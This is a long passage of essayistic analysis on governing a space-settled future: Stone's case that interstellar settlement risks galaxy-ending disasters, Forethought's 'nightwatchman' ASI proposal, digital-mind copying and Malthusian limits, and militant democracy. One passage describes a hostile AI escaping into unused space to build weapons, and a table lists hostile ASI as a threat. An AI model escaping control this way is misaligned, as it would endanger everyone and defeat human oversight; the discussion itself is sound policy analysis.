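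### Stone's argument against settling the stars

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that the lack of enforcement would eventually be fatal. Stone lists disasters that might spread across a whole galaxy, whereas a nuclear war can ruin one planet and a supernova can ruin several star systems. One is vacuum decay. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, an experiment with enough energy might tip a small region into a more stable state, and that region would grow at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Another is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds and attacks every civilisation the copies detect.

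The rest of the argument is that settlers around different stars would be too far apart to act as one civilisation, and that their values would drift. Each system would have some small chance of starting a disaster, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Since one disaster could destroy everyone, the total risk would grow with the number of systems and over the centuries.

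Suppose that people settle a billion systems and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such a disaster. The chance that none of them does so in a given century is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

The chance of lasting ten centuries is 1/e¹⁰, or about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, each system's risk would have to be about one in a billion billion per century.

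The argument needs only one of these disasters to be real. Stone offers the following guesses, and the last column multiplies them together:

| Possible disaster | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
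| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Hostile ASI | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| War with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |

If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one was both possible and deadly enough would be 99.6%. Without self-replicating machines, ASI and aliens, it would be about 74%.

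Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy. He thinks the government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every way a disaster could happen, watch everyone who might be causing one, and be able to stop them. If it met an alien civilisation, it would have to absorb it or cooperate with it. He admits that several of these requirements basically describe God, and that the result sounds very authoritarian.

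### Weak points in the argument

Stone has since become less confident. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), he puts the chance that such disasters are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate that there is about a 25% chance that anyone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, even with the most advanced technology physics allows. These figures are guesses too, but they are far below the near certainty that Stone's table implies.

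Uncertainty about physics also changes the calculation, because every system obeys the same laws. The billion-system calculation treats the risks in different systems as independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that nobody can cause such a disaster, and a 50% chance that each system has a two-in-a-billion risk per century. The average risk is still one in a billion, but the chance of surviving ten centuries rises from 0.005% to about 50%, and it stays there however long the future lasts. Stone can therefore say that a disaster is nearly certain if one is possible, but not that it is nearly certain overall. A 50% chance of losing everything would still be far too high for a permanent guarantee.

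Settlers might also share values. Stone thinks this is one of the best reasons to be less alarmed, because civilisations that all reached the same moral conclusions would probably all refuse to risk destroying everyone. Civilisations might behave alike, too, if they relied on similar AI systems. But the agreement would have to be almost complete. If one star system in a million rejected it, a billion star systems would include a thousand dissenters, and a single dissenter might be enough to destroy everyone.

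Good defences would help against some of the dangers. In 2025 Stone expected attackers to win at the limits of technology, but he now leans towards defenders. For example, a settlement could surround itself with debris that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. He knows of no real defence against vacuum decay, except perhaps to keep fleeing at nearly the speed of light.

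Strong defences would also protect societies that abuse their own people. Avi Parrack, commenting on Stone's first post, imagines a society that tortures its people without end. Its neighbours might launch ships to fight a just war, only to find on arrival that they could do nothing. Parrack also worries about competition without war. Settlements that put everything into growth could take most of the available resources, while those that spend some of their wealth on art or comfort fall behind. He therefore thinks a universe that favours defenders might need strong government as much as one that favours attackers.

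Speed gives settlers less protection than one might expect. Readers of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* discussed whether two settlements that flew apart at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so that no disaster could cross from one to the other. Special relativity rules this out. If both leave Earth at 0.7 times the speed of light, in opposite directions, their speed relative to each other is

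(0.7 + 0.7) / (1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94

times the speed of light, so a disaster that travels at the speed of light can still catch them. If one group triggered vacuum decay 1,000 years after departure, it would reach the other about 4,700 years later by Earth's clocks. The expansion of the universe would eventually separate them for good. One reader asked an AI model how long this would take, and got an answer of about 20 billion years.

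### Whether spreading out makes humanity safer

Many people support space settlement because it would protect humanity from disasters that strike one world at a time. Ord accepts this but adds, in a passage Stone quotes, that settling more systems creates more opportunities for a disaster that nobody can defend against. A galactic civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of that risk every century.

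These two effects pull in opposite directions, so some number of settlements is safest. Suppose that each has a 1% chance per century of a local disaster that destroys it, and a one-in-a-million chance of starting a disaster that destroys them all:

| Settlements | Chance that local disasters destroy all of them | Chance that one starts a disaster that spreads | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
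| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 1% | 1% |
| 1 million | Almost zero | 63% | 63% |

Three settlements are the safest here, and 10,000 are no safer than one. Different assumptions would give a different number, but if the risk of a spreading disaster is constant and above zero, further settlement always eventually makes things worse.

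Deudney thinks expansion would be dangerous long before anyone reached another star. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that people who can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and that colonies elsewhere in the solar system might become hostile rivals. He would keep the uses of space that serve people on Earth and give up colonisation.

In a 2018 paper on space colonisation and suffering, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that settlers would eventually evolve or redesign themselves into many species with different values and technologies. No central government could police them across the distances between them, and each species would have reason to fear a surprise attack from the others. Torres expects this to cause conflict and suffering on an enormous scale.

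Deudney's warning is better supported, because rival states have already turned rockets into weapons. Torres's warning depends more on attackers having the advantage in interstellar conflict, which Stone now doubts. If defenders have the advantage, distant settlements might leave one another alone, but Parrack's problem of the cruel society would remain.

### A nightwatchman for every star system

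In August 2026, Forethought proposed requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a nightwatchman, an ASI that enforces a short universal code and otherwise leaves people alone. The enforcer would travel with the settlers because nobody can enforce rules across interstellar distances. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people against violence, theft and fraud and does little else.

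Under the code, settlers would have to respect one another's property and could not destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. The property rule is partly meant to prevent a race to claim stars. If anyone could keep whatever they reached first, settlers might burn huge amounts of energy to make their probes slightly faster, and those who cared only about acquiring resources would end up with most of them.

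A nightwatchman would spread its code by letting fast probes leave its system only if they carried a nightwatchman too. To keep a decisive advantage over everyone in the system, it would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new ASIs, and make sure that every new ASI either shared its aims or could not interfere. It would also have to look for superweapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it. Forethought expects this to require audits of how people use computers and other resources, and possibly the monitoring of every large industrial site. Forethought compares the arrangement to Bostrom's freedom tags, but hopes that nobody will need to watch each individual.

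The nightwatchmen could also do some optional work. Suppose that somebody on Earth and somebody in the Andromeda galaxy agree to run certain computations for each other. If one cheated, the other might not find out for more than two million years. A nightwatchman at each end could check the work, so that both could rely on the contract. Nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

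The legitimate authorities would send an updated code to every nightwatchman if everyone voted for a new prohibition or a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers, because it would prefer to delay expansion until people understood physics well enough to know most of them. It doesn't specify who the legitimate authorities are or who could vote. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so collecting votes at its centre and sending back the result would take about 100,000 years.

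A settlement with a head start might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent after it. The nightwatchman would therefore have to be ready before anyone launched a probe that could win a race for resources or cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Slower craft that could not copy themselves might safely leave without a nightwatchman.

The nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. The expansion of the universe will carry galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them, and a disaster in one could then no longer reach the others. Most people who ever live might live after that point, in which case surveillance would affect only a small fraction of all people. But Forethought acknowledges that nobody would then enforce the ban on astronomical suffering.

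### Objections to the nightwatchman

Forethought acknowledges that its proposal is a lock-in, and that a code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress. It also warns that people would find ways around a code that was too narrow, and that somebody might change the code for the worse if changing it was too easy. It responds that people should reflect carefully before they settle on a code, and that the alternatives it considers, such as having a wise AI make all the important decisions in each system, would lock in more.

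Identical nightwatchmen would also share any bug. If each design has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, using one design everywhere creates a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail together. If ten independent designs each guard a tenth of the systems, the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 9.6%, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the settlers. Variety is therefore good protection against a nightwatchman that oppresses the people in its own system, but it increases the risk of vacuum decay, because a single unguarded system could destroy all the others.

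The nightwatchman might have to intrude on people's privacy more to enforce the rule against suffering than to enforce the rule against destroying the universe. Stone thinks that triggering vacuum decay would take at least the energy of a star, and a nightwatchman could notice a project of that size without looking into anybody's home. Suffering may be much easier to hide if digital minds can suffer. A computer that runs tormented minds may look the same from outside as one that runs happy ones, so the nightwatchman would have to examine what the computer was doing. If minds needed little computing power, it might have to examine small private computers too.

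Forethought supports the proposal, but would probably oppose it if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It would not trust any present government with the surveillance involved, but it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stay within a precise remit, perhaps with the help of structured transparency.

This is the right condition, since settlers could never overthrow their nightwatchman. To meet it, engineers would have to prove that the system follows its written rules, and somebody would have to write rules that mean what people want them to mean. A proof can't help with writing the rules, because a machine could follow a flawed definition of "astronomical suffering" perfectly for billions of years.

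### The dispute over torture and slavery

The space governance supplement to the AI 2040 scenario briefly suggests that nightwatchman ASIs could stop settlers from seizing resources that belong to others. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept its ideas about space out of the main text because it worried that discussing how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

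*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had earlier proposed a night watchman for Earth that would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism and stop countries from claiming parts of space too early. It mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering something very similar in 2022. Parrack's comment on Stone's post describes "servant angels", powerful machines with narrow permissions that would escort settlers to new systems and check that what they built was "up to code".

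AI 2040 forbids slavery and torture everywhere, but the supplement concedes that even an advanced ASI might have to think hard about where the boundaries lie. Drawing them requires deciding, for example, which experiences are bad and whether a painful experience is acceptable if a very good life requires it. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader suggested that if an ASI could answer these questions, people could ask it to work out the rest of moral philosophy too, and negotiate over space afterwards. A member of the team largely agreed, and explained that the scenario described particular rules to be concrete. He also accepted that AI systems might not become good at philosophy by default.

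Other readers doubted that two prohibitions were enough. One objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious or secular fanatics. A defender replied that the rules could include some kind of exit right, which the scenario does not specify. He added that live-and-let-live agreements have worked better than most alternatives, but admitted that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. Another reader pointed out that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others might copy them to prove their loyalty. Children in such a society might have a legal right to leave but never want to use it. The defender expected few settlers to choose this, and thought that even strict believers would change over thousands of years. That is plausible for past religions, but none of them had AI to prevent change.

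### What remains of exit

A nightwatchman would let settlers choose nearly all of their own laws. They could found a monarchy, a commune or a society without money, and in that sense they would have far more choice than anyone has today. But they could not escape the code it enforces. Someone who thought the code's rule on suffering was wrong would still be subject to it at any star they moved to.

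Settlers could still put pressure on a local government by leaving, which Hirschman called "exit", but they could not do the same to the nightwatchman, because it would be everywhere they could go. If the code was bad, they could only complain and try to have it changed, so a universal code makes the freedom to dissent more important.

A nightwatchman could also strengthen individuals' right to leave. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* predicts that space settlements will be hard to leave and will need rigid organisation to survive. A governor who controls the air and the ships can easily keep people in. Nozick's framework needs a central authority to protect the right to leave, and a nightwatchman could be that authority, but Forethought's code does not include such a right. Its drafters would have to decide who pays for the ship, since permission to leave is of little use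 to someone with no way to travel. They would also have to either let settlers refuse newcomers or find a place that must accept them.

People could also be allowed to leave for virtual worlds. Stone considers a future in which people live in simulations that machines maintain, with no way to affect anything outside. Parrack imagines something similar, with much greater freedom inside the simulations than outside. People could then live under almost any rules without being able to trigger vacuum decay. But they would depend completely on whoever maintained the computers and could not survive if somebody switched the simulation off, whereas settlers around a distant star might hope to survive a bad decision on Earth.

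### Waiting before anyone leaves

Society could instead keep everyone in the solar system until it had a better answer. Forethought itself would delay departures to give people time to decide on the code. *The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that whoever gets to space first will control vast resources, and that early expansion could lock in present values. People can lift a ban on departures if it proves unnecessary, but may never be able to recall a fast probe.

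Waiting would put only a very small share of resources out of reach. The region that ships from Earth could ever reach has a radius of roughly 16.5 billion light years, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that radius by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year. A delay of 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of it.

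Staying on one planet could do much more harm. If the risk of extinction is 1% a century, there is about a 10% chance that humanity won't survive a delay of 1,000 years. Settlements on Mars or among the asteroids would protect people from disasters limited to Earth, and would still be within a few light hours of an enforcer. Deudney would object even to these. One of Stone's readers recalls Deudney arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because its people would grow apart from Earth and escape its control. A colony on Mars would find it harder to escape control than one around another star, but if it became hostile, it would be much closer to its targets.

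Someone would have to enforce the delay. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays may require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want the profits from space and states fear that a rival will dominate it. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that one country or company could gain more power than the rest of the world combined just by acquiring resources within the solar system. As a first step, it proposes getting countries to agree on a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that rules this out.

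A ban on departures would also have to be enforced against machines that ignore it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that a hostile AI might escape into space that nobody else was using and build weapons there, such as an enormous laser. Preventing this would require a guardian with sensors and ships throughout the solar system. A delay would therefore need a guardian too, but only in this one system, where people could observe its behavior before deciding whether to copy it.

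A ban on leaving for space until somebody has solved galactic government would restrict people who want to leave now, and it might never end, because nobody could prove that the solution would work for billions of years. Opening space in stages would at least give them a date. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the AI 2040 supplement considers distributing 10% of space resources at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The post suggests starting with everything within 1,000 light years. Both schedules are meant to divide wealth fairly, but either could also govern departures, so that the first settlers would test the nightwatchmen before others followed. However, if vacuum decay is possible, even the first stage could destroy everyone.

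## The freedom to copy and create minds, and limits on population

Settling other stars would give people more energy and room, but digital minds that copy themselves could increase demand faster than ships could reach new supplies. A digital mind might be an AI or a copy of a human brain. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, and it is unclear whether any present AI has interests of its own. If such minds become possible and matter morally, a freedom to create any number of them would conflict with almost every promise about how well people will live or how much their votes will count.

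### From Malthus to copying

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, described the underlying problem in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). When incomes rise, people have more children and fewer of them die. The larger population lives off the same land, so each extra worker adds less food than the last, and incomes fall until deaths equal births. In this model, a better plough raises incomes only until the population catches up. *The Logic of the Malthusian* calls the income at which births and deaths balance the subsistence income. It can be well above starvation level, for example where people marry late.

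The last two centuries fit the model badly, because economies grew faster than populations and richer people chose smaller families. Hanson thinks this is temporary. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he argues that if people remain free to choose, some will inherit an inclination toward large families, and their descendants will become a large share of the population. The Hutterites, a North American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century. If such groups at least double every century and the economy eventually grows more slowly than that, income per person has to fall.

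Among humans this could take a very long time, because children need decades to grow up and often reject their parents' values. A copy of a digital mind would have the original's skills and values from the start. On Econlib, Caplan calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but even he thinks it would apply once people could copy minds like software.

Suppose that 10 billion digital minds double in number every year, and that they expand in all directions at the speed of light, which is the fastest anyone could acquire new resources. The volume they have reached grows with the cube of time:

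| Years | Digital minds | Volume reached, compared with year 10 | Volume per mind, compared with year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 quadrillion | 8 | 1/128 |
| 33 | 86 quintillion | 36 | About 1/230,000 |
| 66 | 7 × 10²⁹ | 287 | About 1/250 trillion |

After about 33 years, there are nearly ten billion times as many minds as at the start. Over the next 33 years, the number of minds grows by the same factor again, but the volume grows only eightfold. If each mind used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, then after 51 years they would need the Sun's entire output. Ten thousand more stars like the Sun would be enough for another 13 years.

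Slower copying only postpones the problem. After *t* years of expansion at the speed of light, the occupied volume grows by 3/*t* per year, which is 1% after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. A population that keeps growing by any fixed percentage eventually outgrows that volume. Better computers would help for a while, but unless the energy a mind needs can fall forever, income per mind has to fall towards the cost of running it.

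### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains why a few willing people would be enough, even if most people did not want that many copies of themselves. He considers "uploads", computer models of particular human brains, and imagines one who works as a contract lawyer. She might agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages. Since each copy can reason in the same way, copying continues until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest she would accept. Other lawyers then have to accept that wage or leave the field, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of her.

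In the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make people more productive, which might raise their wages, but wages can fall once machines take over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that wages could fall below what a human needs to survive if production depends on scarce inputs whose supply can't increase quickly. Digital minds could live on such wages if their hardware cost less than human food and housing.

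Hanson expects humans to live off their investments instead. He compares them to today's retirees, whom workers do not rob, partly because workers rely on the same laws. Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016), points out that fast digital minds could live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure that year would be about 40%. Caplan thinks people would copy only docile minds, which would pose little threat. But with generations this short, the small repeated risks discussed earlier would add up within a few years instead of over centuries.

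### Whether lives at subsistence are worth living

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls copied minds "ems". He points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, have lived near subsistence. Poor ems would spend most of their time working, but would not have to suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, and could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement.

Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would feel better about their child's poverty after hearing how common poverty used to be. He also asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson thinks pain is a poor way to motivate skilled workers, since advanced industries rarely use it. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if threatened with pain, but slaves can't, and that fear of execution motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. This is a serious objection to Hanson's picture, but it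 supports giving ems the right to quit, not necessarily limiting their number.

Hanson also argues that an upload who makes many poor copies has chosen them over one rich self, much as parents give up money and leisure for children. But competition would favour minds that make this choice, and Hanson himself expects lenders to look for capable people who value life even when it is short and hard. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when somebody can engineer it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. If a billion copies of one person accept bad conditions, that is weak evidence that the conditions are acceptable, because the copies all started with the same opinion.

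Parrack's worry about settlements that put everything into growth applies to digital minds too. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom warns that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. If two groups start at equal size, and one grows at 5% a year while the other spends more on music and friendship and grows at 4%, the second group will make up less than 1% of the population after 500 years. Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which traits help minds multiply.

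Hanson and Bostrom mostly agree about the direction of change. Both expect competition to remove "frills" that do not pay for themselves, but Hanson expects it to favour careful investors over reckless copiers, so minds would not become as poor as possible. Bostrom would be willing to coordinate the whole world to stop the change, which would probably require something close to a guardian.

### Equal claims on a shared income

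Even generous institutions could fail if anyone could create new minds entitled to their support. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes an economy so rich that 5% of it could give every human $40,000 a year. If 10 billion digital minds had the same right to this money and their number doubled every year, each recipient would get about $30 a year after ten years.

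Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that dividing the money by need would be no better for humans. A sum that keeps one human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Some digital minds might also be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, in which case a strict utilitarian would give them all the resources.

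Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider this almost ideal, and humans could still be far richer than they are today. If enforced, a fixed share would also protect humans however many digital minds there were. But it would not stop the digital minds from multiplying until their 99.99% was split so many ways that each was poor.

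### Family size as a human right

In May 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic human right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when. In December the biologist Garrett Hardin attacked this idea in "The Tragedy of the Commons". He compared parents to herders on a shared pasture, each of whom gains from adding an animal while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. In a welfare state, he argued, parents likewise leave part of the cost of their children to others. He thought asking people to restrain themselves would fail because those who listened would leave fewer descendants, so he called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

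Hardin was wrong about the near future. Women had about five children each in 1968 and have a little over two today, and births fell sharply in many countries that never limited family size by law.

China introduced its one-child policy around 1980 and allowed all couples two children from 2016. The government says its birth limits prevented 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang reject this figure, because births per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three by 1979, and would probably have kept falling as the country grew richer. The earlier fall came during a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, which also involved coercion. The demographer Daniel Goodkind estimated in 2017 that all the restrictions since the early 1970s had reduced China's population in 2015 by 360 to 520 million. The demographers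 disagree mostly about which countries to use as a guide to how China's birth rate would have changed without the restrictions.

The coercion is better documented than the benefit. In 1983 alone, doctors performed about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under official pressure. Officials imposed heavy fines and often refused to register unauthorised children, which made it hard for those children to go to school or see a doctor. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without registration. Many parents wanted their one child to be a son, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, while the natural ratio is about 105. The government later tried to encourage births, but they kept falling, to about one per woman.

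This history is a strong reason to distrust any government that wants to decide who may have children, but it is much weaker evidence that digital populations would limit themselves, because human values had time to change before the descendants of large families could outnumber everyone else. If only ten of 10 billion digital minds chose to double their number every year and the rest never copied themselves, the descendants of those ten would outnumber the rest after 30 years.

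### Which freedoms carry over

Limits on human births are especially cruel because governments enforce them on people's bodies. A government could instead prevent copying by denying access to a computer, though searching the computer that runs a digital mind might be as intrusive as searching a brain. People also want children to love and to leave something behind. A copy or two might satisfy similar wishes, but it is hard to see why anyone would need a million. Digital minds would also want to survive accidents, and could store backups to do so. Backups need no income unless somebody runs them, so a floor could protect them almost without limit while restricting the number of running copies.

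Treating digital minds more strictly than humans could look like prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules humans would accept if they had the same abilities. If people could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, they would surely limit its use. This test supports a rule about the speed and cost of reproduction that applies to humans and digital minds alike, but not a ban on copying for digital minds alone.

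Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes to make it obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that choosing a digital mind's preferences may be different, because the mind may have no natural default and so its programmers have to choose something. It might also lack the hidden desires that would make an engineered human miserable. This is a reasonable defence of choosing preferences, but it doesn't give creators the right to choose whatever they like. Shulman and Bostrom would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

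The case for reproductive freedom is weaker still when a company creates minds for labour. The company may lack the sympathy that parents usually feel, and could delete each worker as soon as a better version came out. Its freedom to create workers is closer to a freedom to do business, which governments already restrict to protect workers. Somebody who creates minds to win an election has hardly any claim to reproductive freedom, since the purpose is to dilute other people's votes.

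### Quotas and tradable permits

Any limit on creating minds has to apply wherever a mind could run. Hanson assumed in 1994 that running a brain at human speed would take 10¹⁵ instructions a second, though other estimates differ widely. A single H100 chip performs roughly that many low-precision operations a second, so if he was right, chip tracking would have to cover individual machines. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers, partly to detect the hidden suffering discussed earlier. They suggest a digital inspector that sees everything, reports only crimes, and then discards its memories. Its code could be public so that everyone could check it. But Hanson expects that some people would use cryptography to hide copies even from a world government.

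The simplest limit is a quota. If no mind ever dies and each may create one other during its life, every generation adds the same number of minds, so with a minimum waiting time the population grows linearly. Resources that grow with the cube of time could support this for a very long time. If each mind may create two, each generation is twice as large as the last, and no rate of expansion is enough. A permanent floor could therefore promise everyone the right to create one mind, but not two, for as long as new resources lasted.

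To enforce a quota, inspectors would have to know how many minds were running and who created each one. If a group hid 1,000 minds and doubled them every year, it would have a billion after 20 years. At 20 watts each, they would use 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty large power stations, so inspectors would probably notice the heat or the electricity use. But by then, deleting the minds would mean murdering a billion people, and letting them keep everything would reward the group that broke the rule. Punishing the creators would be fairer, but China's unregistered children show how easily such a punishment falls on those created, who had no choice.

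Tradable permits would let people who wanted more descendants buy the right from those who wanted fewer. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed this for humans in 1964. Every woman would receive 22 certificates, enough for 2.2 children, and could sell any of them. Each birth would require ten. Boulding thought the system would reduce inequality, because rich people would spend their money on children and poor people could earn money by having few.

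With digital minds, permits might instead go to whichever company expected the most profit from a new worker. If owners could delete an old mind and reuse its permit, they would have a reason to delete minds that were slightly out of date. A permit should therefore cover one act of creation and then expire. Inspectors would need the same records as for a quota, plus a register of permit sales. Forged permits would also make the real ones less valuable.

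### Endowments and taxes

Another approach is to limit poverty instead of population size. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that creators could be required to set aside enough money to give each new mind a good life without further help. They would also allow some "free" descendants, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. Setting money aside for a new mind is the reverse of Hanson's loan, which lets a copy begin life in debt.

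The size of the endowment needed depends on its return. If a good life costs $1,000 a year, an endowment earning 2% has to be $50,000. If growth slows and the return falls to 0.1%, it has to be $1 million, and at a return of zero no sum lasts forever. A lasting right to a certain amount of energy would therefore be a better permanent guarantee than money.

Inspectors would have to find new minds and check that each had an endowment and that its creator had not pressured it into giving the endowment back. A country that ignored the rule could produce cheaper workers and drive down wages elsewhere. But minds that already had endowments could still live on them, so this remedy would survive some cheating better than a quota would. Its main weakness is that rich people could still create far more minds than poor people could.

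Hanson would rather tax uploads and copies than forbid them, and give the revenue to people who would otherwise lose out. He admits that, counting each copy separately, this would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich. A tax on energy or raw materials would require less intrusive monitoring, because officials could measure usage without having to determine which computations were minds.

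A tax alone would not keep minds above subsistence, however. It would make each mind more expensive to run, so copying would stop sooner, but the last copies would still earn only enough to live on. If the government divided the revenue equally among all minds, each new copy would bring in another payment, so the tax would partly subsidise copying. Giving each founding family a fixed share would avoid this, because its copies would have to split it. Anyone who evaded the tax could grow faster than those who paid it, and settlements beyond enforcement could evade it openly.

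### Limits on votes

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that if digital minds can vote, a society must give up equal votes, restrict the creation of voters, or accept that power goes to whoever can afford the most copies.

One alternative to equal votes is to cap AIs' combined share of the vote. If 8 billion humans shared 70% of the vote and 10 trillion digital minds shared 30%, each human vote would count about 2,900 times as much as a digital one. This would protect humans, but it would be hard to justify to a digital mind that was otherwise like a human. Officials would also have to decide whether an uploaded human counted as human or digital. Goldstein and Salib compare changes to voting rules with the US Senate, which gives small states as many seats as large ones. A separate chamber for digital minds would follow the same principle, and could give each group a veto over the other.

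Bostrom and colleagues describe a voting rule under which a creator divides one vote with each copy or child, so that a family's total stays the same however much it multiplies. The rule could treat humans and digital minds alike. But a member of a family of a million would have only a millionth of a vote, even if centuries of separate life had given the family's members quite different opinions. Bostrom and colleagues also mention Hanson's idea of giving more votes to minds that run faster. This would stop people from running huge numbers of slow, cheap voters, but it would favour those who could afford to run faster.

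Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding AIs that simply do what a particular human wants, since their votes would duplicate that person's. Applying this rule would require officials to examine how an AI forms its opinions, which would threaten its freedom of thought. Goldstein and Salib also suggest requiring random variation in the political views of new AIs. A cap would need much less monitoring, because officials would only have to know which registered voters are digital, while dividing votes would require a record of each mind's ancestry. Under either rule, a creator would gain no votes from hidden minds unless somebody forged their registration. Hidden minds could still work, campaign, hack or fight, so voting limits would protect elections but not anyone's income.

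Even constitutional protection for these rules might fail if digital minds had enough votes to change the constitution. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, as one defence, creating a supermajority of happy digital minds designed to support the arrangement. Such minds might sincerely approve of it, but their approval would give later generations very little evidence about whether the founders had been right.

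## Opposing and amending a permanent charter

A supermajority of contented digital minds is only one way to stop later voters from undoing a guarantee. A society can also make repeal legally impossible, restrict the people who argue for it, or do both. Under the United States Constitution, no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but Americans are free to campaign against this rule. Honduras's 1982 constitution did both. It forbade presidents to serve again, made that ban unamendable, and excluded anyone who proposed changing it from public office for ten years.

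### Militant democracy and its critics

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled to the United States, made the classic case for restricting opponents in "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" (1937). He thought fascism was less a set of ideas than a technique for winning power. Fascists stirred up emotion and used free speech, free assembly and elections to gain the power to abolish them. Loewenstein described measures other European countries had taken against fascism, such as banning party militias and political uniforms. He argued that democracies should be willing to suspend fundamental rights temporarily in order to survive. The term "militant democracy" now refers to the doctrine that a democracy may restrict people who use its freedoms to try to abolish it.

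The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His "paradox of tolerance" is that a society that tolerates everyone without limit will let the intolerant destroy it, and tolerance with it. People often leave out the rest of the note, where he says suppression would be most unwise as long as argument and public opinion can keep the intolerant in check. He wanted to keep the right to use force against people who refuse to argue and instead answer with fists or pistols.

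John Rawls proposed a narrower rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). An intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because it would do the same to them. But the others should restrict it only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. Rawls hoped that members of such a sect would come to value the freedom they lived under, provided the sect was not too strong at the start and did not grow too fast.

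The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had already rejected this approach in "Defence of Democracy" (1932). He wrote that a democracy that survives by force against the will of the majority has stopped being a democracy. Democrats, he argued, should stay true to their flag even as the ship sinks, and hope that the ideal of freedom will revive. The Nazis came to power a year later. Freedom did revive in West Germany, but only after foreign armies won a war that killed tens of millions. No foreign army could end a permanent world tyranny, so people living under one would have no reason to share Kelsen's hope.

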